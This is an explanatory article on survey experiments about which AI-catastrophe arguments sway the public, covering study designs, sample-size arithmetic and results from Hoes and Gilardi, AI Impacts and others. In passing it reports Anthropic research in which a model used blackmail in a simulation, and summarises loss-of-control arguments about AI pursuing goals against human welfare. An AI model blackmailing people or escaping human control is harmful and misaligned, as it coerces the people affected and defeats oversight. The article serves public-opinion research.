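# Survey experiments on which AI catastrophe arguments persuade the public

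## How a test of AI risk messages works

In survey experiments on AI risk messages, researchers show members of the public an argument that artificial intelligence could do great harm, then measure whether opinions change. The aim is to learn which arguments persuade people, of what, and by how much. Academics want to know this to understand how the public thinks about a new technology, while advocacy groups and their pollsters need to decide what to put in a speech or an advertisement. Many of the studies by these groups and pollsters are not experiments. A message test is any study that shows people a message and records their reaction. In a survey experiment, researchers also randomly assign who sees which message, so they can attribute a difference in opinion to the message.

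Most of the messages belong to one of five families. The sentences in quotation marks illustrate each family and come from no particular study.

- Loss of control, the claim that advanced AI may act against human wishes and prove impossible to stop: "Once these systems outthink us, we may be unable to switch them off."
- Misuse, the claim that people will use AI to cause large-scale harm: "A terrorist with a chatbot could build a biological weapon."
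- Race, a claim about competition between companies or countries. Some people use it to warn of haste ("Companies are cutting corners on safety to beat each other") and others to oppose slowing down ("If America pauses, China wins").
- Job loss and other present harms: "AI will put millions of truck drivers and office workers out of work."
- Corporate accountability, which presents the danger as the fault of powerful companies: "A few billionaires are gambling with our future, and they answer to nobody."

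The first two often come with talk of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People mix the families freely outside a questionnaire. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), named job losses as the main worry, then brought up the killer robots of the film *Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government lets AI companies do as they like, and rejected the idea that America must do whatever China does. Researchers who want to know which argument persuades have to write a separate text for each.

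### Random assignment and the control group

People who choose to read about AI catastrophe were probably already more worried about it than others, so comparing readers with non-readers would reveal little about the effect of reading. Random assignment removes this problem. A computer randomly decides which participants see the message, so the groups are alike on average in age, party, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

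The group that sees no message, or one on an unrelated matter, is the control group. The treatment effect is the average outcome among people who saw the message minus the average in the control group:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{message}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), from a related line of research, illustrates the procedure. Participants first stated their belief on a topic and were then randomly assigned to receive either a general warning or no warning. They talked with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, then stated their belief again. Everyone had the conversation, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the warning.

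Random assignment differs from random sampling, which concerns who takes part, and a study can have one without the other. The AP-NORC poll discussed below drew on a panel that NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruits by probability methods. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults from an online company's volunteers, set quotas for gender, age, race and region, and reweighted the answers to match the population. Many survey experiments also use online volunteers. The effects these experiments estimate are sound for the people who took part, but the same message might have a larger or smaller effect on the rest of the country.

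### Four designs and what each can show

Of the four common designs, only the comparison between randomized groups yields a treatment effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites such a result from the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, who found that exposure to existential-risk narratives raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. The finding about current harms depends heavily on a control group, because researchers need to estimate how concerned participants would have been without the narratives.

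A before-and-after study asks the same people the same questions twice. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at a Harvard book talk where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Outside news can hardly explain a rise within one evening, so something about the event very likely caused it. The cause may have been the arguments or, as Kestin and Soares point out, social pressure to report a higher number after such a talk. They also note that the audience had chosen to come, and about half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results.

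The two designs combine well. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 815 people before and after they read a randomly assigned packet of articles. Four of the packets described AI systems neutrally, two of them in language that credits the systems with human traits and two without it. The effect of the humanlike language is then a difference between two changes:

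$$\left(\bar{Y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{humanlike}} - \left(\bar{Y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{plain}}$$

Anything that shifts both groups equally, such as answering a survey twice, cancels out when their changes are compared. Asking the questions beforehand also reduces noise. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8, analysing changes requires only about 40% as many participants as comparing the final answers alone. However, repeating a question may reveal what the researcher is looking for.

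Hou and colleagues found little or no effect of humanlike language, though they caution that an effect could be too small for their sample to detect. They also tested a fifth packet, called "Doomsday", made of articles on catastrophic risks and major societal harms. After reading it, its 97 readers viewed AI's impact on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. For this packet, however, the reported analysis compares readers only with their own earlier answers. That matters most for the result on safety testing, because the questions on that topic differed between the two surveys, which could explain part of the drop. Subtracting the change among readers of the neutral packets would have corrected for this. The packet also combined several arguments, so even a clear effect would not show which of them worked.

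Rankings measure how compelling people find each message relative to the others on the list, not whether it changes their opinions. In MaxDiff, the most common ranking method, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set, and the analyst turns the picks into a score for each message. Someone who already fears for their job may pick the job-loss message because it repeats what they think, in which case it has not changed their opinion. A message can also rank first on a list where every message is weak.

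In a focus-group dial test, participants turn dials to show their approval while a script plays, and the trace shows at which phrases approval rises or falls. This is a good way to find words that people dislike. Researchers cannot estimate an effect size from the trace, because the groups are small, there is no control group, and liking a sentence is different from changing one's mind about a law.

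### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers ask whether people support a law on AI safety. In a control group of 500, 60% say yes. In a group of 500 who read a message first, 65% do. The estimated effect is five percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. Chance alone produces gaps between groups, though, and the standard error measures how large such gaps typically are:

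$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{500} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{500}} \approx 0.031$$

The standard error is about 3.1 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about six points, to each side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly −1 to +11. The message may have raised support by eleven points, had no effect, or slightly lowered support. The researchers cannot distinguish the effect from zero, and people often misread such results as evidence that the message failed.

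Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four tests in five will detect it. For a rise from 60% to 65% the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

With 500 people per group, the test has only about a 37% chance of detecting a true five-point effect (its power). An estimate also has to exceed about six points to be distinguishable from zero, so if the true effect is five points, any test that detects it will overestimate it. This is a reason to be suspicious of striking results from small studies.

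Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so comparing arguments takes large samples. If one message lifts support to 65% and another lifts it to 63%, showing reliably that the first works better takes about 9,000 people per group. Showing that a message works five points better in one half of the sample than in the other takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a five-point effect overall. A study can therefore be large enough to show that warnings about AI change opinion but far too small to show which warning works best or for whom.

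Weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, adds further uncertainty. For a survey of 1,330 adults, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68, which is the factor by which the variance grows. The margin of error is 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 under the simple formula that ignores weighting. The survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

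### Effects in standard deviations

Many studies use scales instead of yes-or-no questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, asked people to rate AI from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). A 0.2-point shift is a larger share of a five-point scale than of a seven-point scale, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average.

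*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which members of the public rated a hypothetical AI project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The control group averaged 0.04, with a standard deviation of 1.32. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations on that scale would be 0.13 points, the same as if about one person in eight raised their rating by one point and no one else changed theirs. The five-percentage-point rise in the worked example is also about 0.1 standard deviations, since a yes-or-no answer split 60 to 40 has a standard deviation of 0.49.

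The two ways of reporting can give different results, because someone who goes from strong to mild opposition raises the average on the scale but not the percentage in favour.

### Why the starting level matters

Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96% did. That figure could not have risen by more than seven points. When most people already agree, a message has little room to raise agreement, so a small effect may reflect the ceiling more than the argument. Finer scales leave somewhat more room to detect a change. Strong agreement, which started lower, rose from 73% to 85% at the same talk.

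In autumn 2026, Americans were near that ceiling on some questions and well below it on others. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24–28, in which 64% said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China, according to Fortune. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

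Question wording moves these levels by several points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, with 16% unsure, while YouGov (2026) recorded 71% on a similar question in May. Gaps like that are as large as many treatment effects, so researchers compare a message group with a control group that answered the same question in the same week, rather than with another poll.

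The room for a message to persuade people also differs by topic and audience. In May, 65% of adults told CBS News (2026) that AI will reduce the number of jobs. In the study covered by *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), a bare majority of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses people. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans found development too fast, so a message arguing this had nearly twice as much room among Republicans. In both parties, there was more room to persuade people that the risks of AI are very serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans already held that view.

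When support for a position starts high, messages have more room to lower it than to raise it. Gallup had earlier used a forced choice, a question that makes people pick between two stated positions. Respondents could choose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or to develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents. Among Democrats, a new warning could raise that support by at most 12 points, while an argument against the rules could lower it by as much as 88.

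## How much reading about AI catastrophe changes people's concern

People who read a warning about AI end up somewhat more worried than a control group who do not. The difference is usually between 3% and 13% of the length of the answer scale. A typical result is a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. Researchers took nearly all of these measurements within minutes of the reading.

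### Headlines about extinction

In the largest test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They tested what they call the distraction hypothesis, the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention to a speculative future catastrophe and away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

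One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. The first study, on February 1, 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and nobody took part twice.

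Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies, meaning that they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. There were 69 hypotheses. With so many, a few will look like real effects by luck, so the pair also report P-values adjusted for the number of tests. (A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.)

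Extinction headlines most clearly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe. On a 1–5 scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, and both increases remained statistically significant after the adjustment. The third study also asked the question on a 1–10 scale, where the increase of 0.31 points was not significant after the adjustment (adjusted P = 0.25). The effect was 6% to 7% of the five-point scale but only about 3% of the ten-point scale. If the standard deviation was near 1.3, as on other five-point questions about AI, then 0.28 points is roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

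The measure of capability is ambiguous, however, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe while doubting that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study and added separate questions on how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. They describe only the effect on capability as consistent.

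On the distraction hypothesis, they report seven estimates of what extinction headlines did to ratings of immediate harms:

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
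| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI can do everyday harm too. The exception is the second study's −0.42, a drop that the distraction hypothesis predicts. It is larger than the rise in catastrophic concern on a scale of the same length, and narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce the drop, and its P-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The discrepancy might be due to chance, or it might arise because half of the second study's participants were British or because each person rated only one statement about immediate harms instead of all of them.

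The experiments therefore give good evidence against a large distraction effect and weaker evidence against a small one. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce attention to present ones. The finding also applies only to individual opinion. Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so extinction might crowd out other AI problems in news coverage and legislation even if it doesn't do so in readers' minds.

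Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

### Longer articles produce larger shifts

A team at Georgia State University found bigger effects in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024 the team surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel matched to the census. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, and another read a 405-word one on its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. The risk article warned of serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write, so the experiment tested the effect of a general warning about AI rather than that of an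 extinction argument.

All the questions used 1–7 scales. Compared with the control group, readers of the warning gave AI's expected effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life a rating 0.80 points lower. Their support for developing AI further was 0.67 points lower. They were also more likely to agree that scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI applications (+0.31), and had less faith that science solves more problems than it creates (−0.22). The article on benefits moved the first two answers in the other direction, by 0.40 and 0.24 points, so the bad news was at least twice as powerful as the good. (The team gives exactly the same figures, −0.67 and +0.24, for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. That may be a coincidence or a slip.)

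Readers of the warning rated federal regulation of AI 0.21 points more important than the control group did, about a quarter the size of the effect on their expectations. The article on benefits did not detectably lower support for regulation.

However, the team filtered the groups differently. It removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so impatient people could remain there if they passed a separate attention check. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 and 877 in the other two, either because the team assigned more people to it or because it removed many from the others. People who patiently read 400 words may well differ from those who don't, for instance by caring more about regulation to begin with. The 0.21 result is therefore the least secure. The larger results are more secure because both article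 groups went through the same filter and still ended up 1.2 points apart in their expectations of AI.

Hou and colleagues used an even longer text, a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. It combined extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and research by the AI company Anthropic in which a model used blackmail in a simulation. They did not subtract the change among readers of the four neutral packets from the change among Doomsday readers, but they published the averages needed to do so.

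Belief that AI is good for society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale among Doomsday readers and rose by about 0.10 among neutral readers, a difference of half a point. The difference for faith in safety testing was also about half a point. Comparison with neutral readers matters most for fear of losing control of AI. Agreement with statements about this fear fell in every group, probably because the statements in the second survey were more extreme. Someone can accept that humans may rely too much on AI without accepting that humans may be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, which Hou and colleagues classed as inconclusive, but by an average of 0.55 among neutral readers, so the Doomsday packet raised fear of losing control by about 0.4 points relative to the neutral texts. The estimate is about 0.2 against people who read neutral texts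 about language models and 0.6 against those who read about recommendation systems. With 97 Doomsday readers, the smaller figure is close to what chance could produce.

The packet did not change readers' expectations about AI replacing human workers. This fits the Zurich result, in that reading about catastrophe did not reduce a more ordinary worry.

Dividing each effect by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison:

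| Experiment | What people read | What they rated | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, study 1 | Five headlines with opening lines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +0.28 (1–5) | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, study 3 | The same | The same | +0.31 (1–10) | 3% |
| Georgia State team | A 405-word article | AI's effect on daily life | −0.80 (1–7) | 13% |
| Georgia State team | The same | Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 (1–7) | 3.5% |
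| Hou and colleagues, after subtraction | Seven to eight pages | AI's effect on society | −0.50 (five points) | 13% |
| Hou and colleagues, after subtraction | The same | Fear of losing control | +0.41 (five points) | 10% |

More reading seems to go with larger shifts. This fits an older experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), in which 55% of people who read a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" supported AI development, compared with 58% of those who didn't read it. But these studies also differ in their questions, participants and dates, and nobody has varied the length of one text while holding the rest constant. Content and tone could matter as much as length. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, identifies fear and credibility as the keys to raising perceived risk. The research group AI Impacts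 has tested eleven arguments separately, whereas each text in the table mixes several.

### Early tests of news articles and videos

The first measurements came from the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that raises public awareness of extinction risks. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, it began showing people real articles and videos about AI risk and surveying them before and after. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, reported ten of these surveys, each with 50 people. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

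Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* (2023) covers a second round, which tested seven news items on 350 Americans in April 2023. The estimate rose after every item, with increases ranging from about 4 points for a Fox News article to 11 for a Time essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0–10 scale.

Those rises are similar in size to the randomized effects, but they are not treatment effects. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of each rise came from people guessing which answer the researcher expected. The ranking of the news items is even less reliable. The best and worst items differed by about seven points, but with 50 people per item, two equally persuasive items could easily differ by eight if individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points.

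Georgiadis, from the same group, found that awareness increased in 40% of participants on average, but this figure needs even more caution. Participants listed three possible causes of extinction before and after reading, and the researchers counted anyone who moved AI up the list or added it. Anyone who moved AI down counted as showing no effect, so random changes of mind could only add to the total. People are also likely to think of AI when they list causes of extinction a few minutes after reading that AI could be one.

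### An hour with the argument

People at a live event hear far more about AI risk than people who read a headline. At the Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin deliberately raised counterarguments, such as the argument that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. For the survey question on extinction or disempowerment, participants were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of the 89 matched participants, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down, so the six-point average rise that Kestin and Soares found came from a minority of them.

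The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the arguments, estimates rose by 12 points on average and nobody's fell. The average rise was 10 points among the 31 with moderate familiarity and 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. The groups started from similar estimates, so a ceiling effect cannot easily explain the pattern. People who already knew the arguments had presumably taken them into account. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, though, and people who had just heard a surprising argument might have been more inclined to say they had known little.

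This audience was unusual. Its average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 13.5% among Georgiadis's online participants, though the questions differed. The book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who find that claim absurd mostly had no reason to attend. The survey therefore cannot show how sceptics or the general public would react to the talk, including whether it would make some sceptics less worried.

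Without a control group, the survey also cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the event. Randomly assigning some attendees to complete the second survey before the talk would have helped show how much answering twice changes responses. Isolating the effect of the arguments would require more, such as a comparable event where a critic had equal time. Forty people answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the results from people who answered both overstate the change. Both authors were also on stage, one of them to make the case.

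### How long the effect lasts

None of these researchers surveyed their participants again days or weeks later, and no published study of any message about AI catastrophe appears to have done so. Georgiadis suggested that about half of the effect might persist, but took that figure from research on other subjects.

The best recent evidence on persuasion in general suggests that effects fade faster over longer periods. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) re-contacted people five to ten months after text conversations about British policy issues. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and that of talking to a human from 7.3 to 0.4. Those conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so it would be surprising if reading five headlines had a more lasting effect.

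Repeated exposure may work differently. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) reports how many Americans name AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The samples are small, at around 300 people, and the group calls its method rough. The rise reflects years of news and progress in AI, not just warnings. It does mean that the randomized experiments of 2024 tested people who had heard less about the subject than people have today. If familiarity weakens the effect, as it seemed to at Harvard, the same headlines would probably change fewer people's views now.

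## Loss of control compared with misuse

Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. But misuse arguments may not change more minds, since people may already believe them. The experiments with headlines and articles can't show which kind of argument persuades more people, because most of their texts mixed several dangers. Only one published experiment on the public appears to have tested the two kinds separately, and it was too small to rank them.

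### What people already fear

The most direct comparison is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on September 30. When asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it.

In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The two results are compatible. The survival question didn't specify how the threat would arise, so someone who expects terrorists to build a plague with AI's help could also say they were concerned. People who fear both dangers still had to pick one in the other question. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm". The figures show that more people worry chiefly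 about human users, but they don't measure how much more each person worries about one danger than the other. A third of adults chose autonomous agents, and recent warnings about rogue AI agents may have raised that share.

Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a more detailed survey by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The top three were all things that people do with AI: spreading misinformation, scamming or manipulating individuals, and controlling a population under an authoritarian regime. Job losses came fourth, autonomous weapons sixth, the gradual handover of decisions to AI seventh, and superintelligence 13th.

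The gap between the top three and superintelligence is too wide to be due to chance. Many of the middle ranks could easily change places in another sample, so the ranking is not good evidence that people fear a gradual handover more than a sudden takeover. Although superintelligence ranked thirteenth, average concern about it was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned".

Wording probably accounts for part of the ranking. Every participant read a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the definition of superintelligence began by calling it a "hypothetical scenario". The definition of misinformation mentioned deepfakes and fake accounts, which most people have come across. A rating of concern combines how bad a problem would be with how likely it seems, and a problem that already exists seems more likely.

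People also mentioned misuse when they explained their distrust in their own words. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) draws on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, two-thirds of whom did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were inaccurate information, malicious use by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. The last reason could include a fear of AI escaping control, but it could equally be a complaint about lax regulation.

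People who worry more about AI misuse also tend to worry more about loss of control. In the Clearer Thinking survey, concern about any one problem correlated with concern about all the others, at 0.48 on average. Someone who worries a lot about scams, for example, probably worries more than average about superintelligence too.

### Why a hostile AI takes more explaining

To accept a misuse argument, a reader has to believe that AI could be a dangerous tool and that someone would be willing to use it, and readers already know that such people exist. To accept a loss-of-control argument, a reader has to believe that an AI could have its own aims, that those aims could conflict with human welfare, and that people would be unable to stop it. A reader who rejects any one of these three claims has no reason to accept the conclusion.

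Some people reject the argument that humans could lose control of AI. In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, then asked them to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of those who disagreed. Nearly 9% of them wrote that AI would stay under human control, and 5% wrote that AI could not cause harm, often because it isn't sentient or has no feelings. One person did not see "why AI would want us to be extinct". Another saw far more danger in governments using the technology on their own people than in a rogue AI.

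Such objections weaken the loss-of-control argument but not the misuse argument, because an AI that only does what humans tell it to would still obey a terrorist. Only a minority raised them, though. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. The survey also predates the wide use of AI agents, and fewer people may now believe that AI can't act without step-by-step instructions.

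In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found another obstacle across nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants: people infer moral qualities from a machine's intelligence. In two pilot studies, participants rated an AI comparable to current models, then read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. After reading about the jump in intelligence, they rated the AI as both more moral and more dangerous.

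A warning that AI will soon be smarter than people may therefore undermine itself. It makes AI seem more powerful, but it may also make AI seem more likely to know right from wrong and to care about it. The usual loss-of-control argument depends on what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a harmful one. When a message mentions only intelligence, people have to guess the AI's goals, and many assume they are good.

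Describing AI as if it had a mind does not seem to be enough to persuade people that it could turn against them. Hou and colleagues found that humanlike language generally had little or no effect, and this held for fear of losing control, even though some of their texts described AI models as thinking and making decisions.

### The AI Impacts test

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published by Katja Grace in September 2024, is the test that did separate the arguments. Grace ran it with Nathan Young. They had been collecting arguments for AI risk and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. Grace calls it a "small and scrappy poll".

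Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, presumably assigned at random, and answered whether they understood it, what they thought of it, and how compelling it was from 1 to 5, before giving their estimate again. About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one.

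In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates started high, averaging 24%, although the median was only 11%.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The same introduction used for the others presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The table groups the arguments by how much estimates rose after people read them, and summarizes their content from the list AI Impacts published.

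| Rise in estimates | Argument | Content in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic |
| Largest | Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands |
| Largest | Speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will dominate humans in the same way |
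| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems pursue goals at odds with human welfare and gain the power to achieve them |
| Middle | Inferiority | AI makes better decisions than people, who hand over most decisions and lose control of the future |
| Low | Black boxes | Developers do not understand how their systems work, so powerful ones may do great unintended damage |
| Low | Large impacts | AI will change the world greatly, and great changes bring great risks |
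| Low | Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that can end badly for everyone |
| Low | Music (dummy) | AI may contribute substantially to music production |
| Lowest | Expert opinion | The typical expert sees a real chance of extinction or similar, for example up to 5% |

In Grace's summary, arguments about "normal human processes getting out of hand" did best, followed by those about "bad new agents". This roughly favors misuse over loss of control, but the categories don't quite match. The catastrophic tools argument is about misuse, and the human non-alignment argument is about people with too much power, but the speed argument is about losing control without a hostile AI. The competition argument is also about a human process, yet it came near the bottom. If the ranking is real, it suggests that people more readily believe in a catastrophe without a hostile machine, whether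 or not there is a human villain.

### Why the ranking is unreliable

With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one. Suppose that individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, which is what one would expect if the 35% of people who changed their estimate typically moved it by about 25 points. The 95% margin of error for one argument's average change is then

$$1.96 \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{45}} \approx 4.4 \text{ points}$$

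The margin of error for a single argument is more than three times the average effect of 1.3 points, and the margin for the difference between two arguments is 6.2 points. If all eleven arguments were equally persuasive, chance alone would typically put the top-scoring argument about seven points ahead of the lowest.

The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed 15 points. If people who changed their estimate typically moved it by only 10 points, the margin for one argument would be 1.7 points, still wider than the average effect. Assuming 15 points, reliably detecting a 1.3-point difference between two arguments would take about 2,100 people per argument, or 23,000 for all eleven.

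Even the overall rise is uncertain. About 455 people read a real argument, so the 95% interval for their average change runs from roughly −0.1 to +2.7 points. Grace also measured that change by comparing answers before and after reading, and did not subtract the change among people who read about music.

Participants' ratings of how compelling they found each argument were evidently a poor guide to persuasion. They rated the dummy argument the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was third from the bottom at raising their estimates of catastrophe. Some may have meant only that AI will contribute to music, which is reasonable to believe but has no bearing on human survival. All eleven arguments had average ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of catastrophe from 26% to zero.

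Expert opinion may have come last because the estimate it cited was lower than many participants' own. Half the participants started above 11%, while the experts' estimate was perhaps 5% or less. Someone who started at 24% and trusts experts should lower their estimate after reading that. The result therefore doesn't show that expert warnings fail to persuade. A fairer test would present the view of an expert who thinks catastrophe is much more likely than the public does.

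### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

The way participants entered their estimates also affected the results. Some typed a number, some dragged a slider, and some chose a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions. Grace attributes this to how hard it is to hit the same point twice without remembering the number, so some of the changes were probably accidental.

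Buttons have the opposite weakness, because someone who goes from 6% to 24% stays in the same range and appears not to have moved. Grace was surprised that people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with text boxes. When someone switches buttons, the recorded change can be large, because Grace calculated averages by treating each range as roughly its geometric mean (the square root of the product of its two ends). The 1–5% button counts as about 2% and the 5–25% button as about 11%, so moving from the first to the second adds nine points even if the person only went from 4% to 6%.

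People who answered using buttons also gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. Young suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A typical answer to an open question about the chance of human extinction may thus partly reflect that few people have a number in mind until asked.

### When people also read the counterarguments

In the first round, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling.

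Grace and Young came to suspect that the counterarguments they had listed under each argument in that round had affected the estimates. On the published list, the objections to the argument about competent non-aligned agents are that AI may not have goals that are bad for humans, and that the same reasoning would apply to corporations. The objection to the argument about catastrophic tools is that inventing a terrible technology does not make its use likely. Grace and Young left the counterarguments out of the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall.

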